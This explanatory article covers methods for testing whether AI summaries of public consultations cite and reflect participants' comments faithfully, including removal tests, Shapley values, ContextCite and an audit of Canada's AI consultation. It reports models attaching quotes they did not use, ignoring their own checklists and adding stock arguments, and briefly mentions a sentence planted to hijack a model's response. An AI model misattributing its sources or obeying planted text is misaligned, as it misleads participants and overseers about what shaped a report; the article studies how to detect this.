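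Extracting excerpts first doesn't remove the influence of the model's training. A model given only "the last bus has gone by then" can still add a stock argument of its own. A model also does the extracting, and it may well choose lines from a long interview that resemble arguments common in its training data. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared researchers' analysis of interviews with two versions of an analysis by GPT-4o. The version with extra background material was markedly worse at choosing excerpts. The model's themes were also more general than the researchers' themes, and the researchers found three themes that neither version had captured.

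The model can also change a comment's meaning when it turns a quote into a claim. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured the bias that several language models introduced when they improved people's posts on contested topics. Rewriting a comment as a short, neutral claim is a similar task, though the study didn't test it.

Merging adds to the risk, because the model then works from several claims that it wrote itself. It might merge A's, B's and C's requests into "Better public transport would support the night-time economy". The three quotes beneath this claim would be real, and the comments would have helped to produce it. But no resident made the economic argument, which is a familiar one for later buses and would have come from the model.

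It also matters whether the finished text depends on the extracts. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of dependence in tasks where a model fills in a checklist and then gives a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer marks each rubric item as true or false and adds up the score. The researchers changed some entries and asked for the decision again. If the model was using its checklist, its new decision would follow from the changed entries.

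The twelve models tested often didn't follow their own checklists when those checklists were edited. In a fact-checking task, the models' decisions matched their checklists 72 per cent of the time on average before the edit, but matched both before and after it only 49 per cent of the time. The checklist had some effect, but the models could also see the original claim or answer and often seem to have based their decisions on that.

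This matters for any tool that gives the model both the quotes and the full comments, because the model could write from the comments and merely attach the quotes. Giving it only the quotes prevents this, so the experiment is a warning about one design, not about extraction in general. When Somov and colleagues had a separate program work out the decision from the checklist, most of the problem disappeared. That remedy isn't available for a report's prose, because no fixed rule turns quotes into sentences, but ordinary code could do the counting.

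Extracting quotes first is still the best of the three ways to make a link if the aim is to show where a sentence came from. It establishes that the writing step received the quote, but not how much the model used it.

### No published test on opinion summaries

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether citations in summaries of public deliberation are faithful. The closest studies measure whether a summary matches what people think or includes their views.

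For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had five models write 750 summaries of them. They then recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. This is a sensible way to measure representation, but a high rating isn't evidence of influence, because the raters' opinions weren't used to write the summaries. Participants who recognise their own view in a report may also have had no influence on it, but they know they took part and may assume that this is why the view is there.

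*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) has a model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from a debate summary and compares the result with what the speaker said. This is a good way to find speakers the summary left out. But a speaker who repeats a well-known party position could score well even if the model filled in that position from its training rather than from the summary.

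*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* comes closest to testing whether a cited comment influenced the text. Its proposed system would use knockout tests to show participants, for example, that contributions 47 and 92 had probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78. That would represent the evidence of influence far more accurately than a bare link. But these numbers are illustrative, and the paper describes a framework without results from a working system.

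An organiser could adapt the existing tests with fairly little work. To plant a phrase, they would add "worry about disabled parking" to D's comment about deliveries, run the tool again and see whether the link moves from E to D. They would also need several runs with nothing planted, because otherwise they could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the planting. Khan and Bhuyan could make their model give the same output each time, but many tools give slightly different results on each run. Sensemaker put about one comment in ten under a different topic on a repeat run.

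The organiser would learn more by altering the cited comment. Suppose they change E's worry from disabled parking to somewhere to leave a cargo trike, which a model is unlikely to think of by itself. If the new report mentions cargo trikes, E's comment shaped the sentence. If it still mentions disabled parking and cites E, the model has post-rationalised, because nobody else in the consultation raised the subject. The same test on A's comment would be harder to interpret, since the report would probably still ask for later buses because of B's and C's comments.

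## Measuring influence by removing comments

An organiser can measure A's influence directly by deleting A's comment, running the whole tool again and comparing the two reports. This requires the original comments and votes, the prompts and the same version of the model, so a resident would have to ask the council to do it.

To compare participants, the organiser has to turn each comparison into a number. Let *N* be the set of all participants, *N*∖{*i*} everyone except participant *i*, and *v* a score for the report that the tool makes from a given set of people. Then

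leave-one-out score of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N*∖{*i*})

For a consultation, the simplest *v* is 1 if a given sentence appears in the report and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers often choose a different *v*. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) is about sharing revenue among the people whose writing goes into a summary, so its *v* is the summary's usefulness. If adding a comment only replaced one sentence with an equally useful one, the comment would score zero on that measure, even though it had changed the report.

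### The high street, worked through

Under the council's rule, a theme needs two comments, or one comment and an agreeing vote. Without A's comment, B and C still ask for later buses, so the sentence stays and A scores 1 − 1 = 0. B and C each score 0 for the same reason. Without E's comment, the sentence about disabled parking disappears, so E scores 1 − 0 = 1. Without F's vote, E's comment has no support and the sentence disappears, so F also scores 1. Neither sentence depends on D.

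It seems odd to give A, B and C nothing when they are the only reason the report mentions buses. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, handles this differently. Imagine that the participants join the consultation one at a time in a random order, and that the tool writes a new report after each arrival. A participant's Shapley value is the average change in *v* when they arrive, taken over every possible order:

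*φᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

Here *φᵢ* is the Shapley value of participant *i*, and *n* is the number of participants. *S* is a group of people who might have arrived before *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is that group with *i* added. The sum Σ runs over every such group, including the empty one. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of groups of that size, and dividing by it gives each group size equal weight.

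For the bus sentence, only A, B and C matter, so *n* can be 3. Adding A first makes no difference because one comment isn't enough, and adding it last makes no difference because B and C have already met the condition. Adding A second makes a difference of 1, whether B or C was added first. The sum is therefore 0/1 + (1 + 1)/2 + 0/1 = 1, and A's value is 1/3. For the parking sentence, whichever of E and F is added second completes the pair, so each has a value of 1/2.

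| Participant | Sentence | Source link? | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Later buses | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | Later buses | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | Later buses | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| E | Disabled parking | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| F | Disabled parking | No | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | Neither | No | 0 | 0 |

A has a link and a leave-one-out score of 0, while F has no link and a score of 1. Both results are correct because the columns show different things. The link gives readers an example of someone who holds the view. The leave-one-out score shows whether the sentence would have disappeared without this person. The Shapley value divides the credit for the sentence among everyone who could have contributed to it.

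*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists the conditions that make the Shapley value unique, one of which is that the values add up to the total. Here the total is 1 for each sentence. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the total, and in the table they add up to 0 for buses and 2 for parking, so they aren't shares of the credit.

D's zeros don't mean that the tool skipped D's comment. With one agreeing vote, the report would have included deliveries, and D would have scored 1 for that sentence with the same comment.

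### When hundreds of people say the same thing

Suppose 300 residents ask for later buses instead of three. Each comment still has a leave-one-out score of 0, and its Shapley value falls to 1/300. The summary would keep the sentence if any one comment were removed, but would lose it if all of them were. Similarly, a candidate who wins an election by 200 votes would still have won without any one of those votes.

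Ye and Yoganarasimhan warn against taking these zeros to mean that the contributors were worthless. If the council deleted every request with a score of 0, it would delete all 300, and the summary would lose the sentence they support.

The solution is to remove groups as well as individuals. With only three requests, removing A and B together removes the bus sentence, although each scored 0 alone. Removing E and F together removes one sentence, although their scores add up to 2. The effect of removing a group can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' scores, so the organiser has to test the group itself. Adding Shapley values doesn't work either, because A's and B's add up to only 2/3. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025), which compares such scores for sets of arguments, explains that the Shapley value splits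 any joint effect among those who produced it, so it need not match the effect of removal.

The choice of group determines what the test measures. Removing everyone from one neighbourhood, or everyone who sent the same campaign email, is more useful than removing everyone who asked for later buses, which would almost certainly remove the sentence about later buses. If the report stays the same without the 40 people from an estate on the edge of town, they had no influence as a group, perhaps because other people made the same points or because the tool left theirs out. Reading their comments would show which explanation is right.

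Showing that a group of comments influenced a report doesn't show that each comment did. If the phrase "hospital shifts" disappears from the report when the council removes the estate's 40 comments, the phrase may have come from one comment, and the other 39 may have made no difference.

Removing a comment can also fail to show that the model used it. The model might have written the bus sentence from A's comment but, without that comment, written the same sentence from B's. A's leave-one-out score would then be 0, even though A's link is faithful because the comment helped to cause the sentence. Leave-one-out is the right measure of whether taking part changed the report, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that a link is unfaithful.

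### ContextCite: many random removals

Running a tool once for each participant is slow. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster method for a single step, in which a model writes a response from a text it has been given. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the method can calculate how likely the model would have been to write a particular sentence from a different set of sources, without generating new text.

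MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) gives the example of a model that reads an article about cacti and writes that their spines are a defence against herbivores. If the model relied on the article's sentence about spines and herbivores, deleting that sentence should make the model's statement much less likely.

For the council's report, ContextCite would work like this:

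1. Keep the sentence "Residents want later buses" fixed.
2. Toss a coin for each comment and remove about half of them at random.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the fixed sentence from the comments that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 32 times or more, with a new random selection each time.
5. Find the weights *w* that best predict the results from which comments were present:

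log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

The left side is the probability on a scale without upper or lower limits, because a weighted sum can take any value. Each *x* is 1 if that comment was present and 0 if it was removed, *d* is the number of comments, and *b* is a constant. A comment's weight is its score. The fit is "sparse", meaning that the fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a sentence usually depends on only a few sources.

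That assumption keeps the number of removals low. The number needed grows roughly with *k* log(*d*), where *k* is the number of sources that matter to the sentence and *d* is the total number of sources. If *k* stays the same, 1,000 comments need only about one and a half times as many removals as 100. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response.

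Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They checked whether deleting the highest-scoring sources made the model's sentence much less likely, and whether the scores predicted the effects of further random deletions. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including a measure of similarity in meaning like the one some tools use to attach links afterwards. In another test, on texts containing a sentence planted to hijack the model's response, ContextCite ranked that sentence as the most influential more than 95 per cent of the time.

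This is good evidence that the method finds a few decisive sources in a text. The news summaries are the closest of these tests to a consultation, but a news article doesn't usually make the same point 300 times, as the comments in a consultation might. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when many sources contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were removed.

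The council's rule shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the organiser records whether the bus sentence appears, instead of its probability, and fits the weights without the sparse method. A's weight is then the chance that A's comment determines whether the sentence appears, which happens when exactly one other request remains after the coin tosses. With *m* requests, that chance is (*m* − 1)/2^(*m*−1). For three requests it is 1/2, so random removals detect an influence for A that leave-one-out misses. For ten requests it is under 0.02, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1. For 300 it is practically zero, since about 150 requests remain in each round.

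Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside the results of a few removals and checking whether the scores predict them. An organiser should do this before relying on the scores for a consultation.

### Points the model already knows

A comment can also get a low score because the model would have made the same point without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared how four removal-based methods, including ContextCite, ranked the same passages before and after a model had learned the material in training. With one small Llama model, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. A low score might therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that it was relevant but the model had already learned its content.

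In a consultation, both cases count as no influence. If the model would have mentioned disabled parking without E's comment, E made no difference, even if the comment fully supports the sentence. But the council would probably want to know which case applies, because in the second case the model may be adding stock arguments to the report.

Leave-one-out removal scores aren't much help in detecting when a model has answered from memory instead of from the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, they concluded that it had answered from memory. They found this for 1 to 16 per cent of the claims they could test, depending on the model. Removal scores rated only 0.54 to 0.67 at picking out those claims across six models,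 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Replacing a detail in a comment therefore shows where a point came from better than deleting the comment does, but the replacement has to be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model relied on its memory instead of the source for 4.6 per cent of claims. This rose to 16.3 per cent when they moved dates by more than a century. A larger model often detected the change and flagged a problem with the source. The cargo trike suggested earlier for E's comment would be plausible enough, since a resident might well mention one.

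### Cheaper methods

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the response, though the same removals can be reused for every sentence in it. Several newer methods need less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that reflect how much it draws on each earlier word. These weights are an unreliable guide to influence on their own, so the researchers removed text from a set of training examples and learned which of the model's attention components best predicted the effects. The method needs no removals for a new text, and it performed about as well as methods that do them every time.

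Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score at once. They weaken all the sources slightly in random combinations, instead of deleting them, and use the model's response to estimate the effect of deleting each one. If the model responds smoothly enough, the number of model calls depends on the accuracy required, not the number of sources, which would be very useful for a consultation with 50,000 comments. So far, they have tested the method on one question with 12 short passages and a model with a billion parameters, and they say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

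All three methods need the model's probabilities or other internal values, which a council using a commercial model may not have. Patel and colleagues avoid this requirement by having a model split a finished answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. Ordinary arithmetic then gives Shapley values for those ratings. The method used less than 6 per cent of the computing that a full calculation took.

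The method saves work by not running anything again, so it measures support rather than influence. If A, B and C support the bus sentence equally well, each gets a third of the credit, as in the earlier table. For disabled parking, E would get all the credit and F none, because F wrote nothing for the model to rate. A late email could also earn a share, as with similarity search.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan run the summary again for each combination, but they reduce the number of combinations by grouping similar documents. They calculate a Shapley value for each group and divide it equally among the members. On summaries of Amazon reviews, this gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than standard shortcuts. Giving every review an equal share was off by more than 150 per cent on average, and weighting reviews by their relevance to the question was off by more than 30 per cent. Any tool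 that treats relevance as a sign of influence may therefore misjudge influence.

In a consultation, the method would group A, B and C together. But because it relies on embeddings, it could also include somebody who wrote the opposite, so a person should read the groups before dividing the credit.

### Influence before the writing starts

ContextCite and its successors test one step at a time. A deliberation tool has several steps, so an organiser who tests only the last one will miss any influence comments had in earlier steps.

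F's vote is an example of influence that removing comments misses. The votes decide which statements Sensemaker's model summarises before it starts writing. If the organiser keeps the same selection and removes the statements one by one, E's statement may get a high score, but F has no text to remove. The organiser would have to run the selection again without F's vote to see that E's statement would have dropped out.

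Topic finding causes a similar problem. If D's complaint led Talk to the City to create a subtopic, that subtopic is already in the instructions when the writing step begins, so removing D's text at that point doesn't affect the subtopic.

Testing only the last step can also exaggerate influence. In the earlier Forage example, the model wrote from the top two passages, A's and B's. Removing A's passage from the writing step might change the answer, but if A were removed from the whole collection, C's passage would move up into second place and the answer might stay the same.

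Tracing influence back through each step recovers some of what is lost. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations in which an AI agent's later messages build on its earlier ones. With one model, applying ContextCite only to the final message found 41.6 per cent of the original sources, and tracing back step by step found 85.7 per cent. For a consultation, this would mean testing which claims influenced a sentence, and then which comments influenced those claims. It still wouldn't find F, because a vote influences which text is selected without being part of that text.

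The same problem can arise within the writing step. ContextCite scores each sentence while holding the earlier ones fixed. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a response says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for 1990 may have little effect on the second. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a score explains something only relative to what the test holds fixed. If the council's report went on to say "They feel cut off in the evenings", the score for that sentence would leave out any influence A had through the first sentence.

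### Telling influence from noise

A tool can produce different reports when run twice on the same comments, so if the bus sentence disappears after the council removes A's comment, it might have disappeared anyway.

Several steps add to the variation. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) notes that repeated runs of topic models, including language models, find different topics in the same texts. Sorting varies too, as it did in Jigsaw's repeat runs of Sensemaker. Judgements seem to vary more than descriptions. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers gave a model the same paper and 44 questions eight times. The average similarity between answers was 0.66, and answers that called for an assessment varied more than those about what the paper contained.

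An organiser can reduce the variation by fixing the list of topics in advance. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer comments, reports that a fixed list made repeated answers more stable, but that rebuilding the list could bring the instability back. Fixing the list also hides any influence that participants had on it. Settings that make a model give the same output for the same input don't fully solve the problem, because removing a comment changes the input. Removing even an irrelevant comment can change which others share a batch, and a small early change can lead to a different report. Removing a few comments unrelated to buses is therefore a useful control.

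With a tool that varies, influence is a change in probability. Let *p* be the chance that the sentence appears when everyone is included, and *q* the chance without A. The influence of A's comment is *p* − *q*, and the organiser has to estimate both by running each version many times. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

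The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the sentence appears in 60 per cent of runs with comment A and 40 per cent without it, which is a fairly large influence, the formula gives 94 runs of each version to test that one comment.

If the organiser tests 1,000 comments in this way and none of them had any influence, about 50 would still seem to have some, because 5 per cent of the tests would be false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5 per cent, the organiser has to raise the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.06, which increases the runs needed for each version to 288.

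| Test of 1,000 comments | Runs of the whole tool |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one run of each version | 1,001 |
| Leave-one-out, 94 runs of each version | 94,094 |
| Leave-one-out, 288 runs of each version | 288,288 |
| Removing 20 groups in turn, 94 runs of each version | 1,974 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders, no repeats | About 100,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, no repeats | About 10³⁰¹ |

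The last figure is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, one run for every possible combination of participants. In 2024, Talk to the City cost under $10 for a hundred long answers. At that price, a single run on 1,000 comments would have cost up to $100, the first row up to $100,000 and the second over $9 million. Cheaper models would reduce these costs, but few councils will want to do the 94,094 runs in the second row.

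Removing comments in groups is far more practical than removing them one at a time, and a group's effect is usually larger, so it is easier to distinguish from noise. A council that wants to know how much influence individual comments typically have could test 50 chosen at random, which would take 4,794 runs. It could also test a single comment after a complaint, which would take 188 runs.

No number of runs can show what a comment did to the report the council published, because that report was only one of those the tool might have written. The runs can show that A's comment raised the chance of the bus sentence from 40 to 60 per cent, but not whether the comment made the difference in that report.

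### Agreeing with the result

With the direct test this expensive, it is tempting to measure how closely the outcome matches what each person wanted. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this with AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents representing invented people divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers measured an agent's influence by the similarity between its person's preferred budget and the group's final one:

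similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |*preferred share* − *final share*|

The sum runs over the priorities, and a result of 100 means that the two budgets are identical.

Suppose five residents, A to E, each propose how to divide the council's transport money, and the council takes the average. The resulting budget gives 40 per cent to buses, 20 per cent to disabled parking and 40 per cent to delivery bays. A proposed the same split, so removing A's proposal would not change the average. D proposed spending everything on delivery bays. Without D's proposal, the average would have been 50 per cent for buses, 25 per cent for disabled parking and 25 per cent for delivery bays.

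| | Preferred budget | Similarity to the final budget | Final budget without this person | Change caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 20 / 40 | 100 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 0 points |
| D | 0 / 0 / 100 | 40 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 15 points |

The last column uses the same measure of distance, half the sum of the differences. A has the highest possible similarity but no influence, while D has low similarity but moved 15 per cent of the money. In general, people with typical views score well on similarity whether or not they take part.

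This doesn't undermine the study's main comparisons, because Anthis and colleagues assigned the agents' instructions at random. Final budgets were closer, on average, to the preferences of people whose agents were told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Since the instructions were unrelated to how typical people's views were, the difference in average similarity is good evidence that these instructions gave the agents more influence. But one person's similarity score is not evidence of that person's influence, because nobody ran the same discussion without them.

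## What a missing link shows, and how coverage is measured

Four of the six residents in the high street example have no link. A removal test could show whether their input changed the report, but few councils will run one for every resident. Most people who look for their own words and don't find them have to guess why, and many will assume that the tool ignored them. Three of these four residents would be wrong to assume that, though D would have some reason to complain.

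### Why a comment may have no link

| What happened | Resident | Did their input influence the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool dropped a point that nobody else raised | D | No |
| The tool merged the comment with others like it | B and C | They share the credit for the bus sentence with A |
| The page shows only one link per sentence | B and C | As above |
| The statement had too few votes | D, in a tool such as Sensemaker | Possibly, in a part of the report without links |
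| The tool filed the comment under the wrong topic | E, if parking ends up under "Health" | Possibly, but in the wrong place |
| The person only voted | F | Yes, the parking sentence depends on F's vote |

In a large consultation, lack of space can explain nearly all the missing links. A report with 40 sentences and up to three links per sentence can link to at most 120 people. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy had 11,383 respondents, so about 99 per cent of them would have no link in such a report, however well the tool had used their comments.

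Misfiling can also affect thousands of people. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which ran the Canadian consultation, used language models to sort the responses into themes. It aimed to categorise at least 90 per cent of them successfully, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. If the models only just met that target, they put about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses in the wrong place. The true number is hard to guess because ISED didn't explain what counted as success. A misfiled comment may still have influence, for instance by adding to the count for a theme its author never mentioned.

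A comment can also get a full hearing and change nothing, as D's did. D may think the council's two-comment rule is bad, but that is a different complaint from saying nobody read the comment.

### A thousand comments, 150 links

A participant can infer little from a missing link. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 comments helped shape a report. The report cites 150 comments, and 135 of those are among the 600.

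| | Shaped the report | Did not shape it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Not cited | 465 | 385 | 850 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Before anyone looks for a link, the chance that a participant shaped the report is 60 per cent. If there is no link, the chance falls to 465 out of 850, or 55 per cent. If there is one, it rises to 90 per cent. Anyone who took a missing link as proof of no influence would be wrong more often than right. In this example, a link is fairly good evidence of influence, but a missing link is almost no evidence against it.

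Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

odds after = odds before × P(no link | shaped) / P(no link | did not shape)

Before checking for a link, the odds that a comment shaped the report are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Of the comments that shaped the report, 77.5 per cent have no link, compared with 96.25 per cent of the others. The ratio of the first percentage to the second is 0.81. A ratio of 1 would mean that a missing link gave no information about whether a comment shaped the report. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio lowers them to 1.21, which is equivalent to the same 55 per cent probability.

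A missing link would be much stronger evidence that a comment had no influence if the tool linked nearly everything it used. If it cited 570 of the 600 influential comments and the same 15 others, only 30 of the 415 uncited comments (7 per cent) would have influenced the report. Talk to the City is closer to this than a tool that cites one example per sentence, because it pools the quotes from all the claims it merges.

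The result also depends on what "shaped" means. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 comments made a difference by themselves, and 15 of those have links. A participant without a link would then have a 5 per cent chance of having made a difference, only slightly lower than the 6 per cent chance before anyone looked for a link.

### Counting people or counting views

B and C count towards the report's coverage because they can find their request in it, even though they have no link. An organiser can measure coverage by counting people or views, and the two results can differ widely.

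| | High street | With 300 requests for later buses |
|---|---|---|
| People with a link | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 303 (0.7%) |
| People whose view is in the report | 5 of 6 (83%) | 302 of 303 (99.7%) |
| Views in the report | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Leaving out D hardly affects the score if the council counts people and many take part, but if it counts views, D's objection counts as much as a request from 300 people. Somebody also has to decide whether similar requests, such as "buses until midnight" and "buses until one", are one view or two. Publishing both figures would be sensible.

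Anyone can check by hand whether a report reflects what each of six residents said, but an auditor needs software to do this for tens of thousands of responses.

### Auditing Canada's AI consultation

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) has a short passage on each of eight topics, with no source links. ISED says that human reviewers refined the models' analyses and ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives". Geist, a Canadian law professor, criticised the report in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) for what it left out about the results.

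ISED also published the responses themselves, so other people could check the official passages against them. Mahajan did this for the six-sentence passages on two topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". After filtering, there were 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. The paper's abstract gives the total, 5,253, as the number of respondents, but 2,392 people answered on both topics, so there were 2,861 respondents.

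The audit converts every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. A participant's coverage score is the highest cosine similarity between their response and any sentence in the summary:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of participant *i*'s response and *s*ⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence *j*. Using the highest similarity is reasonable because one good sentence is enough to represent a participant.

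For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times for each topic. Mahajan also used software to extract keyphrases from the responses and the summaries, to see how many appeared in both.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
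| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Shortfall | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Participants classed as "excluded" | 421 (16.9%) | 422 (15.3%) |
| Highest "excluded" rate in one cluster | 78.6% | 88.1% |
| Summary keyphrases also found in responses | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Participants' keyphrases also found in the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Several of these figures fall well short of showing that six randomly chosen responses represent the public better than ISED's official summary, although the results give that impression at first.

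### Are six random responses a fair comparison?

The random responses have an advantage over the official sentences regardless of whose views they express, because they answer the same questions as the other responses in the same everyday style, while the official sentences use the language of policy documents. Each random "sentence" is also a participant's entire response, up to three answers joined together, so it can touch on several subjects.

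The shortfall of 8 or 9 per cent might therefore come partly or wholly from style and length. Mahajan lists a comparison that would help settle this, which scores the official summary again after a rewrite to even out its style, but the results section includes no figure for it.

The shortfall is also less unusual than the paper suggests. The averages for the random sets had a standard deviation of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust, so both official summaries are about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random averages follow a bell curve, roughly one random set in 50 would do as badly. The paper puts the probability below one in 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

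A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, gives weaker results. It measures how far the whole collection of responses would have to move to match the summary's sentences, so a lower figure is better. The official education summary scored 0.706, against 0.671 for random sets, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. For trust, the figures were 0.684 and 0.665, a difference of only 0.8 standard deviations, which is small enough that many random sets would have scored at least as high as the official summary.

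Mahajan presents the random baseline as a diagnostic and accepts that six random responses wouldn't make a coherent policy document. An official summary should still beat that baseline, but we can't tell whether this one did without comparing it to random text in the same style.

### About 16 per cent, however good the summary

The audit classes a participant as "excluded" if their coverage score is more than one standard deviation below the average. It found that 16.9 and 15.3 per cent of participants were excluded, close to the share of about 16 per cent that falls below that line in any normal distribution.

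The high street example shows the problem with a line like this. The table gives invented scores for the five residents who wrote comments. The second column gives the scores after the council has added a sentence about D's objection.

| | Original report | Report with D's objection added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 |
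| Average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Line for "excluded" | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| "Excluded" | D | A |

The new report is better for D and no worse for anyone else, but A now counts as "excluded" even though A's coverage has not changed. The average rose and the spread shrank, which raised the cutoff above A's score.

The share for education also stayed close to the normal curve at the audit's other cut-offs. With the cut-off half a standard deviation below the average, 31.8 per cent of participants fell below it, compared with 30.9 per cent in a normal distribution. At two standard deviations below, the figures were 1.6 and 2.3 per cent. These percentages reflect the shape of the distribution and would probably be similar for an excellent summary, so they shouldn't be reported as the share of Canadians whom ISED left out.

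A relative measure can still compare groups with one another, and the audit's more interesting results do that.

### Did the summaries leave out the critics?

Software sorted the responses by meaning into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then named each cluster based on ten of its typical responses.

| Cluster | Topic | Responses | "Excluded" |
|---|---|---|---|
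| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
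| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

The figures only partly support Mahajan's claim of an "unambiguous" pattern in which the summaries covered critics of AI worst. The two clusters at the top of the table were critical of AI, but the sceptics of AI in education were covered almost as well as the people who wrote about workforce skills. The trust topic also had a sceptical cluster, with 415 responses. The published rates for other clusters account for about 412 of the 422 "excluded" participants on that topic, so at most about ten came from the sceptical one. By contrast, half of a cluster that favoured regulation was "excluded".

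A fairer test combines all the critical clusters, including the sceptical ones that did well. On education, about 34 per cent of critics fell below the line, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. On trust, the figures were about 30 and 8 per cent. Critics were therefore roughly four times as likely to fall below the line on both topics. The paper's "up to 90 times" figure comes from comparing clusters at opposite extremes.

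It is less certain that a low score means a missing view. The cluster in favour of transparency and regulation scored low, even though the official passage on trust opens with "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance", which seems to express the same view. Either GPT-4o-mini named the cluster poorly or the score was measuring something other than whether the view was present.

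Length is one possibility. After adjusting for other features of the writing, the shortest fifth of responses scored nearly 0.04 lower than the rest, or about a third of a standard deviation. A short comment can express a view well and still give the software little to match. Tone also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about how. Its discussion lists assertive language as a cause of exclusion, but assertive responses scored slightly higher in its results.

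Mahajan acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that similarity can't distinguish omission from fair generalisation. In the paper's example, a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the consultation summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The summary's wording is quite far from the participant's, but it still includes their concern. Mahajan therefore treats a low similarity score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

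The score can also overstate coverage, because a statement and its opposite can have similar embeddings. Someone who writes that schools should keep AI out of the curriculum may score well against a sentence about integrating AI into the curriculum. This could be why the sceptics of AI in education had such high coverage. If so, their near-zero "exclusion" rate doesn't show that their views were represented, and it isn't good evidence against Mahajan's conclusion.

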